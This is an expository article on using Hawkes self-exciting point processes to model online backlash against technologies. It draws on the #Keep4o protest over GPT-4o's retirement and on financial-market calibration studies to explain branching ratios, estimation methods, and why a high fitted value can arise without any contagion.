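# Hawkes self-exciting models of public controversy and backlash around technologies

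## How a self-exciting model describes a backlash

A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Hawkes (1971) set out the model in general terms in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* and named epidemics as one possible use, since each case of a disease makes more cases likely. Seismologists soon adapted it to earthquakes and their aftershocks. Its popularity has grown sharply in the past twenty years, possibly because of its use in finance, according to Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*. Researchers now also fit it to posts on social media.

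In a public controversy, the events are critical posts, news articles or protests, and each may set off others. The model is attractive because it separates people's responses to earlier criticism from their responses to the technology itself or to anything else outside the stream of criticism. The two are often hard to separate in real data, although the formula makes it look easy.

### From a launch to a list of dates

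Suppose a company launches a product at nine in the morning and complaints appear at 9.04, 9.11, 9.12 and 9.30. Each complaint is an event, and the basic model needs only the times of these events.

The GPT-5 launch shows how much a Hawkes analysis depends on which items are listed as events. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Some of them protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the English-language posts with that hashtag on X over nine days and found 1,482 from 381 accounts, 40% of them replies. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag for eight months in 38 languages and gathered 61,846 posts, but left out replies, reposts and quotations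 to keep posts that stood on their own. That rule is sensible for a study of people's reasons, but a Hawkes analysis would lose the items that most plainly answer an earlier one.

Marketing researchers call the sudden kind of backlash an online firestorm. Pfeffer, Zorbach and Carley (2014), in *Understanding Online Firestorms*, define it as a sudden outpouring of complaints and negative word of mouth, in large quantities, against a person, company or group on social media. Shala, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms*, built a detector around three signs of one: the share of negative comments, the escalation of tone and the number of people who join in. Their 100 firestorm threads on the discussion site Reddit averaged 177 comments from 124 contributors, against 97 comments from 66 contributors in 100 ordinary threads. (They drew most of the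 ordinary threads from science forums, which are calm to begin with, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be elsewhere.)

The definition describes an outcome but not its cause. If ten thousand customers lose the same feature on the same morning and complain without reading one another's complaints, the result is a firestorm by every one of these criteria. Comparing moods before and after a launch also leaves the cause open. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, tracked Reddit posts around AI model releases and found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1. Their design can show that opinion changed when the model changed, but not whether complaints prompted more complaints.

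### Why a burst is not proof of contagion

The obvious alternative to contagion is that people were reacting to the same events, and the #Keep4o posts give this explanation some support. Wu describes the timing as "event-driven" because posting surged around OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o, its announcement of the model's final retirement, and the retirement itself. In Lai's data, 231 of the 598 replies went to the account of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another 60 to the company's, so nearly half were addressed to the target of the protest rather than to fellow protesters. Contagion is still possible, because people who write to Altman can see what others have written to him.

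Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the general problem with a parent's question, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might say yes because Joey inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared taste for danger, or because both are on a collapsing bridge and jumping is safer. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only if Joey inspired him. An observer who sees only the friendship and the two jumps cannot, in general, tell these cases apart.

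Their proof covers the case in which an unrecorded trait affects both who befriends whom and how each person behaves. Joey's past behaviour is then evidence about Joey's trait, which is evidence about Ian's because they are friends, and Ian's trait affects what Ian does next. Joey's past therefore predicts Ian's future even if Joey has no influence on him. Strong assumptions about the form of the process, or good measurements of the trait, can make it possible to distinguish influence from the effect of similar traits. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with social ties also tend to share surroundings, and treats both problems as present in nearly all studies of social networks. For example, followers of the same technology reporter resemble one another and read the same news at the same hour.

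### The intensity

The simplest model of events in time is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently. Posts arrive at a fixed average rate, and the chance of a post in the next minute is the same regardless of earlier posts. At ten posts an hour, the average gap is six minutes. If twenty minutes pass without a post, the expected wait for the next one is still six minutes. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017) derive this property, called memorylessness, in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*.

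The rate of a Poisson process may also follow a curve fixed in advance. If the curve rises sharply at nine on launch day and falls back over a week, the resulting stream of posts looks like a firestorm on a chart, although no post affects any other. To support a claim of contagion, a model in which posts trigger other posts has to fit the data better than this one.

Hawkes let the rate depend on the stream's own past. In the notation most useful here, the intensity at time t is

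λ(t) = μ + Σ n · g(t − tᵢ), summed over all events at times tᵢ earlier than t.

- λ(t), the intensity, is the expected number of events per unit of time at the moment t, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ, the background rate, is the part of the intensity that does not depend on earlier events in the data.
- tᵢ is the time of the i-th past event, so that t − tᵢ is its age.
- g spreads an event's influence over time. It is never negative and integrates to 1, which makes it the probability density of the delay between an event and an event that it directly sets off.
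- n, the branching ratio, is the average number of further events that one event sets off directly.

The product n · g is the kernel, the amount by which an event raises the intensity at each later moment. Hawkes wrote it as a single function and required its integral to be less than 1. Laub and colleagues think it is arguably easier to interpret when split into n, the average number of events that one event directly triggers, and g, the probability density of the delays before they occur.

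Two shapes of g dominate the literature. The exponential form is

g(s) = β e^(−βs),

where s is the age of the event and a larger β means faster fading. It is the default, largely for convenience: the current excess of the intensity over μ sums up the whole past, so a computer can update one number at each event and need not go back through the full list. The power-law form is

g(s) = ((p − 1)/c) · (1 + s/c)^(−p), with c > 0 and p > 1.

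The power-law density, proportional to (t + c)^(−p) at time t after an event, comes from a rule for earthquake aftershocks that the seismologist Fusakichi Omori published in 1894 and Tokuji Utsu later modified. The parameter c sets the time scale of the early decline, and p sets how thin the tail is. Another possible density starts low and rises to a hump, which suits newspapers that need a day to react.

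The choice between an exponential and a power-law g matters most for old events. With β = 0.69 per hour for the exponential form, and c = 1 hour and p = 2 for the power law, half of an event's influence falls within the first hour under either form. After a day, about one part in 17 million of the influence remains under the exponential form, compared with 4% under the power law. Monday's posts therefore have practically no direct effect on Wednesday under the exponential form but still have some under the power law, even though the two can fit the first few hours about equally well.

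For example, if μ is 2 critical posts an hour, n is 0.8 and g is exponential with a half-life of one hour, the intensity after a long silence is 2 posts an hour. If the only recent posts came three hours ago, one hour ago and just now, they add 0.07, 0.28 and 0.55 respectively, which raises the intensity to 2.9. If nobody posts again, it falls back towards 2. Another post would raise it by 0.55, and it would then decline from that higher level.

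Events that come from the background rate μ are called exogenous, which means only that no earlier event in the data triggered them. Events triggered by earlier ones are endogenous. A complaint that a user writes after seeing a television report is exogenous if the data contain no television reports, even if the report prompted many such complaints. An organised campaign can also contribute to μ. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey of online manipulation, treats a simultaneous jump in the background rate across unrelated groups of users as a strong sign of coordinated posting. A product launch would also produce such a jump, so an analyst who doesn't know the day's news could mistake it for coordination.

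### Cascades and the branching ratio

In 1974 Hawkes and David Oakes described the same process as a set of family trees. Outside events, which they called immigrants, arrive as a Poisson process at rate μ. Each immigrant triggers an average of n further events, its children, at delays drawn from g, and each child triggers its own children by the same rule. An immigrant and all its descendants form a cascade. Merging the cascades and ignoring which event triggered which gives a stream with the intensity above.

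The main formulas follow in a few lines. One immigrant has n children on average, n² grandchildren, n³ great-grandchildren. If n is below 1, the mean size of the whole cascade, including the immigrant, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

Immigrants arrive μ times an hour and each leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) events, counting itself, so the mean rate of all events is μ/(1 − n). Hawkes derived this result without using family trees. If the process has a steady average rate R, its average intensity must also be R. Each past event contributes n to the intensity over its lifetime, so R = μ + nR, which gives R = μ/(1 − n).

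*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) shows that the branching ratio n is both the average number of events that each event directly triggers and the fraction of all events that other events trigger. An average cascade has 1/(1 − n) events, of which n/(1 − n) are descendants, so descendants make up a fraction n of the total.

If outside events prompt μ = 2 posts an hour and each post leads to n = 0.8 more on average, the long-run rate is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 posts an hour, of which 2 come from outside and 8 from earlier posts. If a botched launch then brings in 100 extra posts from outside, they lead to 80 more on average, those to 64, and so on, for a total of 100/0.2 = 500 extra posts. With n = 0.9, the total would be 1,000.

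| Branching ratio n | Mean cascade size | Mean rate if μ = 2 an hour | Total from an outside shock of 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |

The totals climb slowly at first and then very fast as n approaches 1. Raising n from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 50 posts to the response, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 500. When n is near 1, a small error in n therefore causes a large error in everything calculated from it. This is one reason why calibration (estimating the parameters and checking that the fitted model describes the data) matters so much.

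At n = 1 the sum has no finite value. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) distinguishes three regimes. When n is below 1, the process is subcritical and every cascade dies out. When n is exactly 1, it is critical, and every cascade still dies out, but the mean size is infinite. When n is above 1, it is supercritical, and a single event can start a cascade that never ends. Even so, at n = 1.2 about 69% of cascades die out, because their first few members happen to have no children.

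The mean also hides a great deal of variety below 1. The number of direct children follows a Poisson distribution, and from this *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (2022) obtains the size of a whole cascade, which follows what probabilists call a Borel distribution:

P(size = k) = e^(−nk) (nk)^(k−1) / k!

For n = 0.8, by the formula, 45% of cascades contain only the immigrant. Four in five have no more than five members, and a small minority have dozens. A company that sees most complaints get no reply therefore cannot conclude from this that its critics don't influence one another. The total after a shock also varies, even if the analyst knows both parameters exactly. For 100 outside posts, the total has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 when n = 0.8, and a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300 when n = 0.9.

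This clustering distinguishes the Hawkes process from a steady Poisson process with the same average rate. At ten posts an hour, both produce 1,680 posts a week on average. The weekly Poisson count typically differs from that by about 40, and the Hawkes count with n = 0.8 by about 200. Unusually quiet and unusually busy weeks are therefore both more common in the Hawkes process, even when nothing changes in the outside world.

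Reading n as the endogenous share of events requires a constant background rate and n below 1. A launch violates the first condition. If the 100 outside posts arrive all at once, and the half-life is again one hour, they set off only about 52 more in the first hour, so roughly a third of that hour's posts are endogenous although n is 0.8. The share approaches 80% only as the cascades die out. Total activity falls more slowly than the influence of any single post.

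Most data also don't show which post triggered which. Hawkes compared his process with a "doubly stochastic" one, in which outside influences make the rate vary at random and events have no effect on one another. For a suitable choice of varying rate, the two processes have the same average rate and the same correlations between event times, so no analysis based on those quantities alone can distinguish them. Methods that use the exact time of every event have more information, but they still need some assumption about how the outside rate can vary. In practice, if n = 0.8 reflects real influence, a company that prevents one outside complaint, say by fixing a fault before a customer encounters it, avoids five posts on average, but if the burst came from a shared cause, it avoids only one.

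### What the basic model leaves out

The formula does not include the content of posts. Every event has the same n, so a furious testimony from a well-known user counts the same as a bare hashtag. Extensions attach a number, called a mark, to each event. The tutorial by Rizoiu and colleagues uses marks for the influence of the person who posts, since tweets by users with many followers tend to get more retweets. Analysts also have to decide how to handle tone before fitting the model. Of the Reddit posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues classified, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral, so a count of everything people write about an AI model includes mostly posts that are not critical. An analyst can sort posts into separate streams and let each excite the others, in a multivariate Hawkes process, which Hawkes also described in 1971.

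The model also leaves out who follows whom. Each event raises one common intensity, as though every critic could see every post. Nor does the model track who wrote each post, which matters in small movements. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the #Keep4o posts in Lai's collection, and one account wrote 79 posts. When one person posts six times in an evening, the fitted n rises because the posts are close together in time, even though the backlash has not spread to anyone else. An n of 0.8 could describe a crowd that recruits new members or a few people who keep posting, and the two call for quite different responses.

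In the basic model, people never tire of the subject. The thousandth post sets off as many replies as the first, and the number of possible events has no upper limit. *SIR-Hawkes* (Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) partly fixes this with a version for a finite audience. It multiplies the intensity by the fraction of the audience that has not yet acted, so in an audience of 1,000 people the intensity is 60% of its usual value once 400 have posted. A cascade that starts with n = 1.5 drops below the critical point after a third of the audience has taken part, and even a supercritical outburst must end. The paper also proves that, with an exponential kernel and no background events, this version has the same expected rate of new events as a standard epidemic model in which people catch an infection, pass it on and recover. It therefore shares that model's assumption that everyone is equally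 likely to meet everyone else. It also assumes that each person acts at most once, unlike the person who wrote 79 posts. Running out of new participants also differs from losing interest. People who have already posted may keep reading but stop caring, in which case n itself falls with time.

The basic model cannot represent an event that calms a dispute, because its kernel is never negative. An apology, a correction or a defender's reply either raises the intensity or leaves it unchanged. To represent a calming effect from OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o, an analyst would have to lower μ or n by hand from that date. Pierre Brémaud and Laurent Massoulié published a more general version, the nonlinear Hawkes process, in 1996. Laub and colleagues illustrate it with events that lower the intensity and a rule that stops it at zero. The events in their simulation are more evenly spaced than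 they would be by chance. Allowing events to lower the intensity also breaks the family-tree description, because an event that prevents a post has no child to count. The mean cascade size of 1/(1 − n) and the mean rate of μ/(1 − n) therefore no longer hold.

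## What tests on data with known causes show about calibration

The figures a Hawkes model gives for a backlash depend on the branching ratio, n, which analysts have to estimate from the dates of posts. They can test an estimation method on simulated data, where they set n themselves. The usual methods have returned values near 1 for simulated data with no contagion. A few real collections allow a rougher check, because retweets and replies carry some indication of what prompted them.

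### Maximising the likelihood

The standard method looks for the parameter values under which the observed event times would have been most probable. Koyama and Shinomoto (2020), in *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors*, derive the formula by cutting the observation period into slices so short that each holds at most one event. In a slice of length δ at time t, an event occurs with probability λ(t)δ and fails to occur with probability 1 − λ(t)δ. Multiplying these probabilities over all slices, letting δ shrink to zero and taking the logarithm gives

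log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt,

where the sum runs over the observed events and the integral over the whole observation period. The sum rises when the intensity is high at the moments when events occurred. The integral is the total number of events that the model expects, and subtracting it stops a model from scoring well by setting a high intensity everywhere. Good parameter values therefore put a high intensity where the events are and a low one in the silences. With a constant background rate, the expected total at the best-fitting values equals the number of events observed.

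The four complaints that followed the nine o'clock launch, at 9.04, 9.11, 9.12 and 9.30, illustrate the calculation if observation stops at ten. A Poisson process with a rate of 4 an hour has an expected count of four and an intensity of 4 at each event, so the product of the four intensities is 256. A Hawkes process with μ = 2 an hour, n = 0.5 and an exponential kernel with a mean delay of five minutes also has an expected count of four, so the integral is the same for both. Its intensity is 2.0 at 9.04, 3.5 at 9.11, 8.1 at 9.12 and 2.3 at 9.30, and the product is 132. The Poisson process therefore fits about twice as well. The close pair at 9.11 and 9.12 favours contagion, but the two isolated complaints count against it more heavily. If the last complaint had come at 9.13, the Hawkes product would have been 674 and the Hawkes process would have fitted better, so four events are too few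 for fitting a Hawkes model.

No formula gives the best values directly, so a computer starts from a guess and changes the parameters step by step until the likelihood stops improving. The search can stop at a minor peak. Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette give an example in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, a study of price changes in a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. For March and April 2001, the highest peak gave n = 0.08, which describes a market that mostly responds to outside news. A search that began elsewhere ended on a much lower peak with n = 1.11, which describes a market about to explode. The usual precaution is to start from many points and keep the best result, although this does not guarantee finding the highest peak.

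Even the highest peak can be misleading. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) argue in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* that in this case it describes little more than how the exchange bundled its messages within a millisecond, and that the lower peak is closer to how people traded.

The search gets harder as the number of streams grows. A Hawkes model of one stream with an exponential kernel has three parameters. A model of two streams that excite each other has ten, and a model of ten streams has 210, unless the analyst imposes some symmetry. Analysts who sort critical posts by platform, community or tone will soon run into this problem.

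A short observation period, by contrast, lowers the estimate of n. Posts written before the first recorded date may have triggered some of the recorded ones, which then look exogenous. Posts near the end of the period trigger others that appear after recording stops. Both effects are worse when influence fades slowly.

### Matching the mean and the variance

A simpler method needs only the number of events in each of many equal windows of time. In a Poisson process, the variance of these counts equals their mean. For a Hawkes process in long windows, the variance is the mean divided by (1 − n)², which is 25 times the mean when n = 0.8. Hardiman and Bouchaud turn this relation round:

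n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

The analyst does not have to choose a kernel shape, which the likelihood method requires. Hardiman and Bouchaud tested the formula on simulated processes with exponential kernels and branching ratios up to 0.95, using windows 20 times as long as the kernel's time scale. The estimates came close to the true values, a little below them when n was high. Windows have to be long enough to contain most of the responses to an event, but short enough that the data supply many of them. With a slowly fading power-law kernel and a true n of 0.99, the distance between the estimate and 1 shrank by only a little more than half each time the windows became ten times longer. (Averaged over every possible sample, the estimate is minus infinity, because there is always some chance that all windows hold the same count and the variance is zero. Hardiman and Bouchaud therefore report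 medians.)

*Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies the formula to bankruptcy counts with a range of window lengths. The range is narrower than Hardiman and Bouchaud had because the series is short and the counts are monthly. A single controversy that lasts a few weeks would allow an even narrower range.

Adding the average cube of the counts makes it possible to estimate the kernel's time scale as well. Palmowski and Puchalska (2020), in *Modeling social media contagion using Hawkes processes*, simulated 20 series with a background rate of 1, a branching ratio (n) of 0.2, and influence that fades at a rate of 1. Their estimates of the background rate were close to the true value, averaging 1.06. Their estimates of the fading rate varied widely and averaged 1.35, and by their figures the estimated branching ratio in single runs ranged from 0.08 to 0.24.

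They then fitted a tweet by the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, using 448 of its 556 retweets. The fitted parameters imply n = 0.68. The model's expected count for the first ten hours was 349 retweets, and the actual count was 342. This agreement is weak evidence because the method chooses parameters that reproduce the average count. The timing matched poorly, as real retweets accumulated much faster in the first minutes than in any of 20 simulations and resembled them only after about 400 minutes. The method assumes that the process has reached a steady rate, which a new tweet from an account with 1.1 million followers has not.

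### Checking a fit by rescaling time

After fitting, an analyst should ask whether the model describes the data at all. The usual check, residual analysis, replaces the ordinary clock by one that runs at the speed of the fitted intensity. The new time of event i is

ξᵢ = ∫ λ̂(t) dt, from the start of observation to tᵢ,

where λ̂ is the fitted intensity. When the model expects 8 posts an hour, a quarter of an hour on the ordinary clock takes two units on the new one. During a quiet night the new clock hardly moves. If the model is correct, the events on this clock form a plain Poisson process with one event per unit of time on average, because the rescaling has removed all the clustering that the model can explain.

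Researchers usually then run two tests on the gaps between neighbouring events on the new clock. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the values 1 − e^(−x), where x is the length of a gap, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model fits. Too many short gaps, for instance, would mean that events cluster more tightly than the model allows. The Ljung–Box test checks whether one gap helps to predict the next.

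Both tests examine only the fitted intensity λ(t), not why it rose. An outside rate that jumps on Tuesday and a long cascade that begins on Tuesday can produce nearly the same λ(t), and therefore nearly the same rescaled times, so a model that attributes the rise to the wrong cause can pass.

### High branching ratios without contagion

Filimonov and Sornette tested the Hawkes model on data they had built to contain no contagion. They generated a Poisson process for each trading day from 1998 to 2012, with a constant rate that matched the number of price changes in the futures contract that day. No event affected any other, so the true branching ratio, n, was zero. Only the rate changed, from one day to the next. They joined the days into two-month series and fitted the model to each.

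The fitted n stayed close to 1 for almost the whole period. Excluding days when trading stopped early, which have very low activity, lowered it somewhat, but it remained above 0.8 and came near 1 again after 2007. Residual analysis did not reject the Hawkes model. The values are high because a model with a constant background rate can fit a run of busy days only as long cascades.

In further simulations they varied one thing at a time:

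| Simulated data | True n | Fitted n |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson events, rate changing daily as in the trading records | 0 | about 1 |
| Hawkes process, background rate changing daily in the same way | 0.3 | often above 1 |
| Two Hawkes series joined end to end, with different n | 0.5, then 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a larger difference | 0.5, then 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Two series joined, background rates 40% apart | 0.5 | 0.9 |
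| Two series joined, background rates 60% apart | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hawkes process with a power-law kernel, 1% of the gaps made very long | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Poisson events with times recorded in one-second bundles | 0 | 0.86 |

The tests on joined series are the most relevant to a controversy. When the branching ratio is 0.5 in one half of a series and 0.3 in the other, the estimate for the whole is 0.8, higher than either, because the model fits the change of regime as extra clustering. A 40% change was enough to raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, and the real trading data changed by a factor of two to five within two months. Attention to a new technology can easily change by more than that in a day.

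Long gaps between events affect only models with slowly fading kernels. Filimonov and Sornette replaced a few gaps in a series with gaps twice as long as its longest one. A power-law kernel can extend far enough to link the events on either side of such a gap, so the fit treats the later event as a late response to the earlier one. With an exponential kernel, the estimate stayed near the true 0.7. A crashed download script could leave the same kind of gap in a collection of posts.

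The bundled times came from the exchange, which sent its messages in packets about a second apart. Filimonov and Sornette imitated this by grouping events into seconds and scattering each group at random within a much shorter interval. Seven unrelated events within a few milliseconds of one another look like a cascade. A Poisson process and a Hawkes process with n = 0.5 both gave a spurious estimate of 0.86, so the estimate depended on the recording system and not on the market. Social media data have a milder form of this problem, since platforms often record times to the second.

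The kernel's shape just after an event also matters. When the true kernel fell from the start but the fitted one rose briefly first, the estimate of n was too high by 0.2 or more, enough to make a process with a true n of 0.8 look critical. Residual analysis usually could not reject the wrong kernel when n was below about 0.7. The Akaike information criterion, which scores a model by its likelihood minus a penalty for each parameter, picked the right kernel, though only on clean simulated data.

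Daily rhythms are another source of bias. A common remedy is to average activity over many days and subtract that average from each day. Filimonov and Sornette give the example of 18 September 2007, when the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates by more than investors expected and trading jumped at about two in the afternoon. An average day has no such jump, so most of it remains after the correction, and the fitted model includes it in its estimate of contagion. A company announcement would have the same effect on a record of posts.

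The mean and variance formula shows the main bias in a few lines. Suppose that half of the time windows average 10 posts and half average 100, because a company was in the news during the busy ones, and that no post influences any other. The overall mean is 55. Each window's count varies as in a Poisson process, which contributes 55 to the variance, and the difference between quiet and busy windows contributes 45² = 2,025. The total is 2,080, and the formula gives

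n ≈ 1 − √(55/2,080) ≈ 0.84.

No post was caused by an earlier one, but an analyst who believed the result would attribute 84% of the posts to earlier ones. If the analyst knew which windows were quiet and which were busy, and analyzed the two groups separately, the variance would equal the mean in each group and both estimates would be 0.

The error also grows with the size of the audience. If ten times as many people used the product and complained in the same pattern, the windows would average 100 and 1,000 posts, and the formula would give 0.95. Complaints about popular technologies would therefore seem more contagious than complaints about obscure ones, even if nobody was responding to anyone else. When the windows differ less, averaging 40 and 60 posts for example, the estimate is still 0.42.

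### The reply from those who found high values

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found that markets have operated at or near n = 1 for many years. Filimonov and Sornette, whose earlier work had put n at about 0.7 to 0.8 in recent years, disputed this finding. They concluded that the biases were large enough to explain it, and compared calibration to "an excursion within a minefield".

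Hardiman and Bouchaud replied to their critics using the mean and variance formula, which requires neither choosing a kernel nor searching for the highest peak of the likelihood. With short windows of 10 to 30 seconds, they obtained values of n similar to their critics', and with a fixed window length they also found that n rose over the years. When they halved the window every 18 months to allow for the growing speed of trading, the estimate stayed constant. When they lengthened the windows for the 2010 data, it rose towards 1. They argue that short windows underestimate n because they miss slow responses.

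The formula gives the same answer for slow responses as for slow changes in the outside rate, and longer windows include more of both, so it cannot settle the dispute. Hardiman and Bouchaud corrected for the daily rhythm of trading but note that, with long windows, they count slow variation in the event rate as part of the Hawkes process. Filimonov and Sornette count most of it as change from outside. Hardiman and Bouchaud add that their conclusion of n = 1 holds only if the Hawkes process describes markets exactly, which they doubt. Anyone who studies a backlash over several months faces the same choice, because a slow rise in hostility could come from critics who persuade one another or from a product that keeps getting worse.

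### Data in which the causes are partly visible

Real data with known causes are rare, but some platforms record which posts respond to others. Koyama and Shinomoto used 223,545 comments containing the word "coronavirus", posted from 19 January to 19 February 2020 on 5,341 submissions to the Reddit forum r/worldnews. They treated the first comments on a submission as externally caused, since news had probably prompted them, and the follow-up comments as triggered.

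The model is a Hawkes process whose background rate can change over time. A penalty on steep changes keeps the background smooth, and the method sets the penalty's strength from the data. The model was fitted only to the times of all comments, without labels separating first comments from replies. The estimated branching ratio was 0.84 in one week and 0.81 in another, with mean delays of 27 and 41 minutes. The estimated background rate closely followed the rate of first comments.

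The estimate of 0.84 happens to equal the false one in the worked example, but it is more believable because of the agreement with the labels, which the method did not use. In a second test, Koyama and Shinomoto estimated n and the delay from one week of data, used the first comments of the following period as the background rate, and simulated the total number of comments 1,000 times. The real totals mostly followed the simulated range.

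This is good evidence that the method can recover the structure of a discussion thread, but weaker evidence about contagion in a wider sense. A first comment may well respond to another thread or to something the writer read on a different site, and a reply deep in a thread may come from someone the news would have brought there anyway. Koyama and Shinomoto accept that they cannot rigorously prove the division into causes when nobody knows the origins of the events.

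Fujita, Medvedev and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media*, ran a similar test on Twitter data with a model in which the effects of earlier events multiply rather than add. They first simulated four cases: a purely external rhythm, weak self-excitation, strong self-excitation, and both causes together. The method identified each correctly. Under strong self-excitation, an ordinary estimate of the rate wrongly suggested that constant outside conditions were changing.

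They then analysed three separate weeks from a set of 13.4 million #bitcoin tweets posted from January to August 2017, treating original tweets as the outside input and retweets as triggered events. The estimated outside rate was close to the rate of original tweets, and large bursts of retweets did not distort it. They set the time scale of responses to 60 seconds in advance. When several tweets shared the same second, scattering them at random within it worked worse than dropping the duplicates. The labels are again imperfect, since an original tweet can be a response to another tweet.

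Koyama and Shinomoto also worked out when the method fails to separate outside causes from self-excitation. If the outside rate changes much more slowly than people respond, the method can tell the two apart. If it changes about as fast, the method finds only self-excitation, and if it changes faster, the method may find only outside causes. On the Reddit forum, people responded within about half an hour, so a television report that brought in a burst of complaints over a half hour would look the same as a chain of replies.

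The method can also miss small outside changes. By their formula, if outside posts average 2 an hour, n is 0.8 and each swing lasts about a day, the method will estimate a constant background unless the typical swing exceeds about half a post an hour.

### When only counts survive

Many records of a controversy give only the number of articles or posts per hour or per day, which statisticians call interval-censored data. The likelihood formula uses the intensity at each event time, so analysts cannot apply it to counts alone. They also cannot treat the counts as independent Poisson variables, because in a Hawkes process events in one hour raise the expected number in the next.

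One approach divides time into bins and predicts each bin's event count from earlier counts. Kirchner (2015), in *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process*, shows that with small bins the expected count is roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of past counts, with weights that approximate the kernel's shape. *Spectral estimation of Hawkes processes from count data* (2020) instead fits the strength of the fluctuations at different frequencies. The simplest version of the binned approach holds the intensity constant within each bin. *A Monte Carlo EM Algorithm for the Parameter Estimation* (2020) points out that with wide bins this ignores excitation inside the bin and biases the estimates, especially when events are frequent relative to the bin's width. It proposes generating possible event times consistent with the counts and fitting the model to those.

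If responses to the Reddit comments take 27 minutes on average, about 59% of direct responses fall in the same clock hour as the comment that triggered them, and about 98% on the same day. A model in which only earlier days can excite the present one would therefore miss nearly all of the contagion in daily counts. Any influence it estimated from one day to the next would more likely come from a lasting outside cause. For events that spread across places as well as time, *Spatio-temporal coarse-grained Hawkes processes* (2026) proposes a replacement for the usual binned approximation.

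Rizoiu, Soen and colleagues (2021), in *Interval-censored Hawkes processes*, replace the Hawkes process with a Poisson process whose rate at each moment is the Hawkes process's expected rate. The Poisson process has the same parameters, but its counts in separate intervals are independent, so the likelihood is easy to write down. In simulations with true branching ratios of 0.6 and 0.95, they recovered both almost exactly, even with only five intervals.

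These conditions were easier than those in a study of one backlash, however. Each fit used 200 simulated series instead of one, and the method was given the formula for the outside rate. When Rizoiu and colleagues hid that formula and supplied the outside and triggered events as two separate sets of counts, the estimate for a true value of 0.6 was 0.73 with five intervals and 0.61 with a hundred. The number of intervals mattered in this test, but it hardly did when the outside rate was known.

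The average path also has a limitation that finer counts cannot remove. With a constant background rate, the average path settles into a flat line, and 2 outside posts an hour with n = 0.8 give the same line as 10 outside posts an hour with no contagion. This method can therefore estimate n only from how activity responds to changes in the outside input.

Analysts often have exact times for some streams and only counts for others. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (2022) uses the average-path likelihood to fit Twitter data, where the interface gave the number of retweets at certain moments but not the time of every one. In *Linking Across Data Granularity*, Calderon, Soen and Rizoiu (2021) extend this likelihood to several streams that excite one another. Their partially censored multivariate model uses the ordinary likelihood for streams with exact times and the count version for the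 rest. They apply it to YouTube views together with tweets, and to daily COVID-19 cases together with news articles. For a technology controversy, the model could combine dated news stories with daily totals of posts, which are often all that a platform will release.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to let the background rate vary in time, as Koyama and Shinomoto do, but the result then depends on how fast the analyst allows it to vary. Filimonov and Sornette warn that a background that is too low at busy moments pushes n up, and one that follows total activity pushes n towards 0. A penalty on steep changes suits slow drift in public interest, but a launch changes the outside rate within minutes. A smooth background cannot rise that fast, so the fit would probably count part of the first wave as contagion. Reporting n for several degrees of smoothness takes little extra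 work and shows how much n depends on that choice.

A second remedy is to enter known outside events as inputs. Rizoiu and colleagues did this for YouTube videos, treating recorded tweets and shares as outside causes of views, and forecast popularity better than an earlier Hawkes-based method. Compiling a complete list of events takes work. If the list leaves out a television report, the complaints it prompted are again counted in the estimate of n. The analyst must also be sure that the inputs come from outside, which is doubtful for news articles because reporters write about online anger. Filimonov and Sornette avoided the problem in their market studies by leaving out days with scheduled economic announcements. That wouldn't work for a study of a backlash, which has to explain those days.

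Hawkes models need to be compared with models without contagion, but a flexible rival can fit almost any data. Koyama and Shinomoto fitted a Poisson process with a varying rate to data from a Hawkes process with a constant background rate. Once the branching ratio n exceeded about 0.29, the fit could show changes in the background rate that had never happened. A fair comparison therefore needs a penalty for flexibility. Filimonov and Sornette left open how well the Akaike criterion, which includes such a penalty, works on noisy data.

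Their experiment also suggests a simple test for any collection of posts. The researcher keeps the real number of posts for each day, scatters them at random within the day, and fits the Hawkes model to the result. If the scattered posts give the same n as the real ones, the estimate reflects only the rise and fall of daily volume. If the real posts give a clearly higher n, daily volume can't fully explain the estimate, but the difference could still come from a morning news report or the hours when people are awake. Scattering posts within each hour instead would account for those effects, but would also hide any contagion that works over longer periods.

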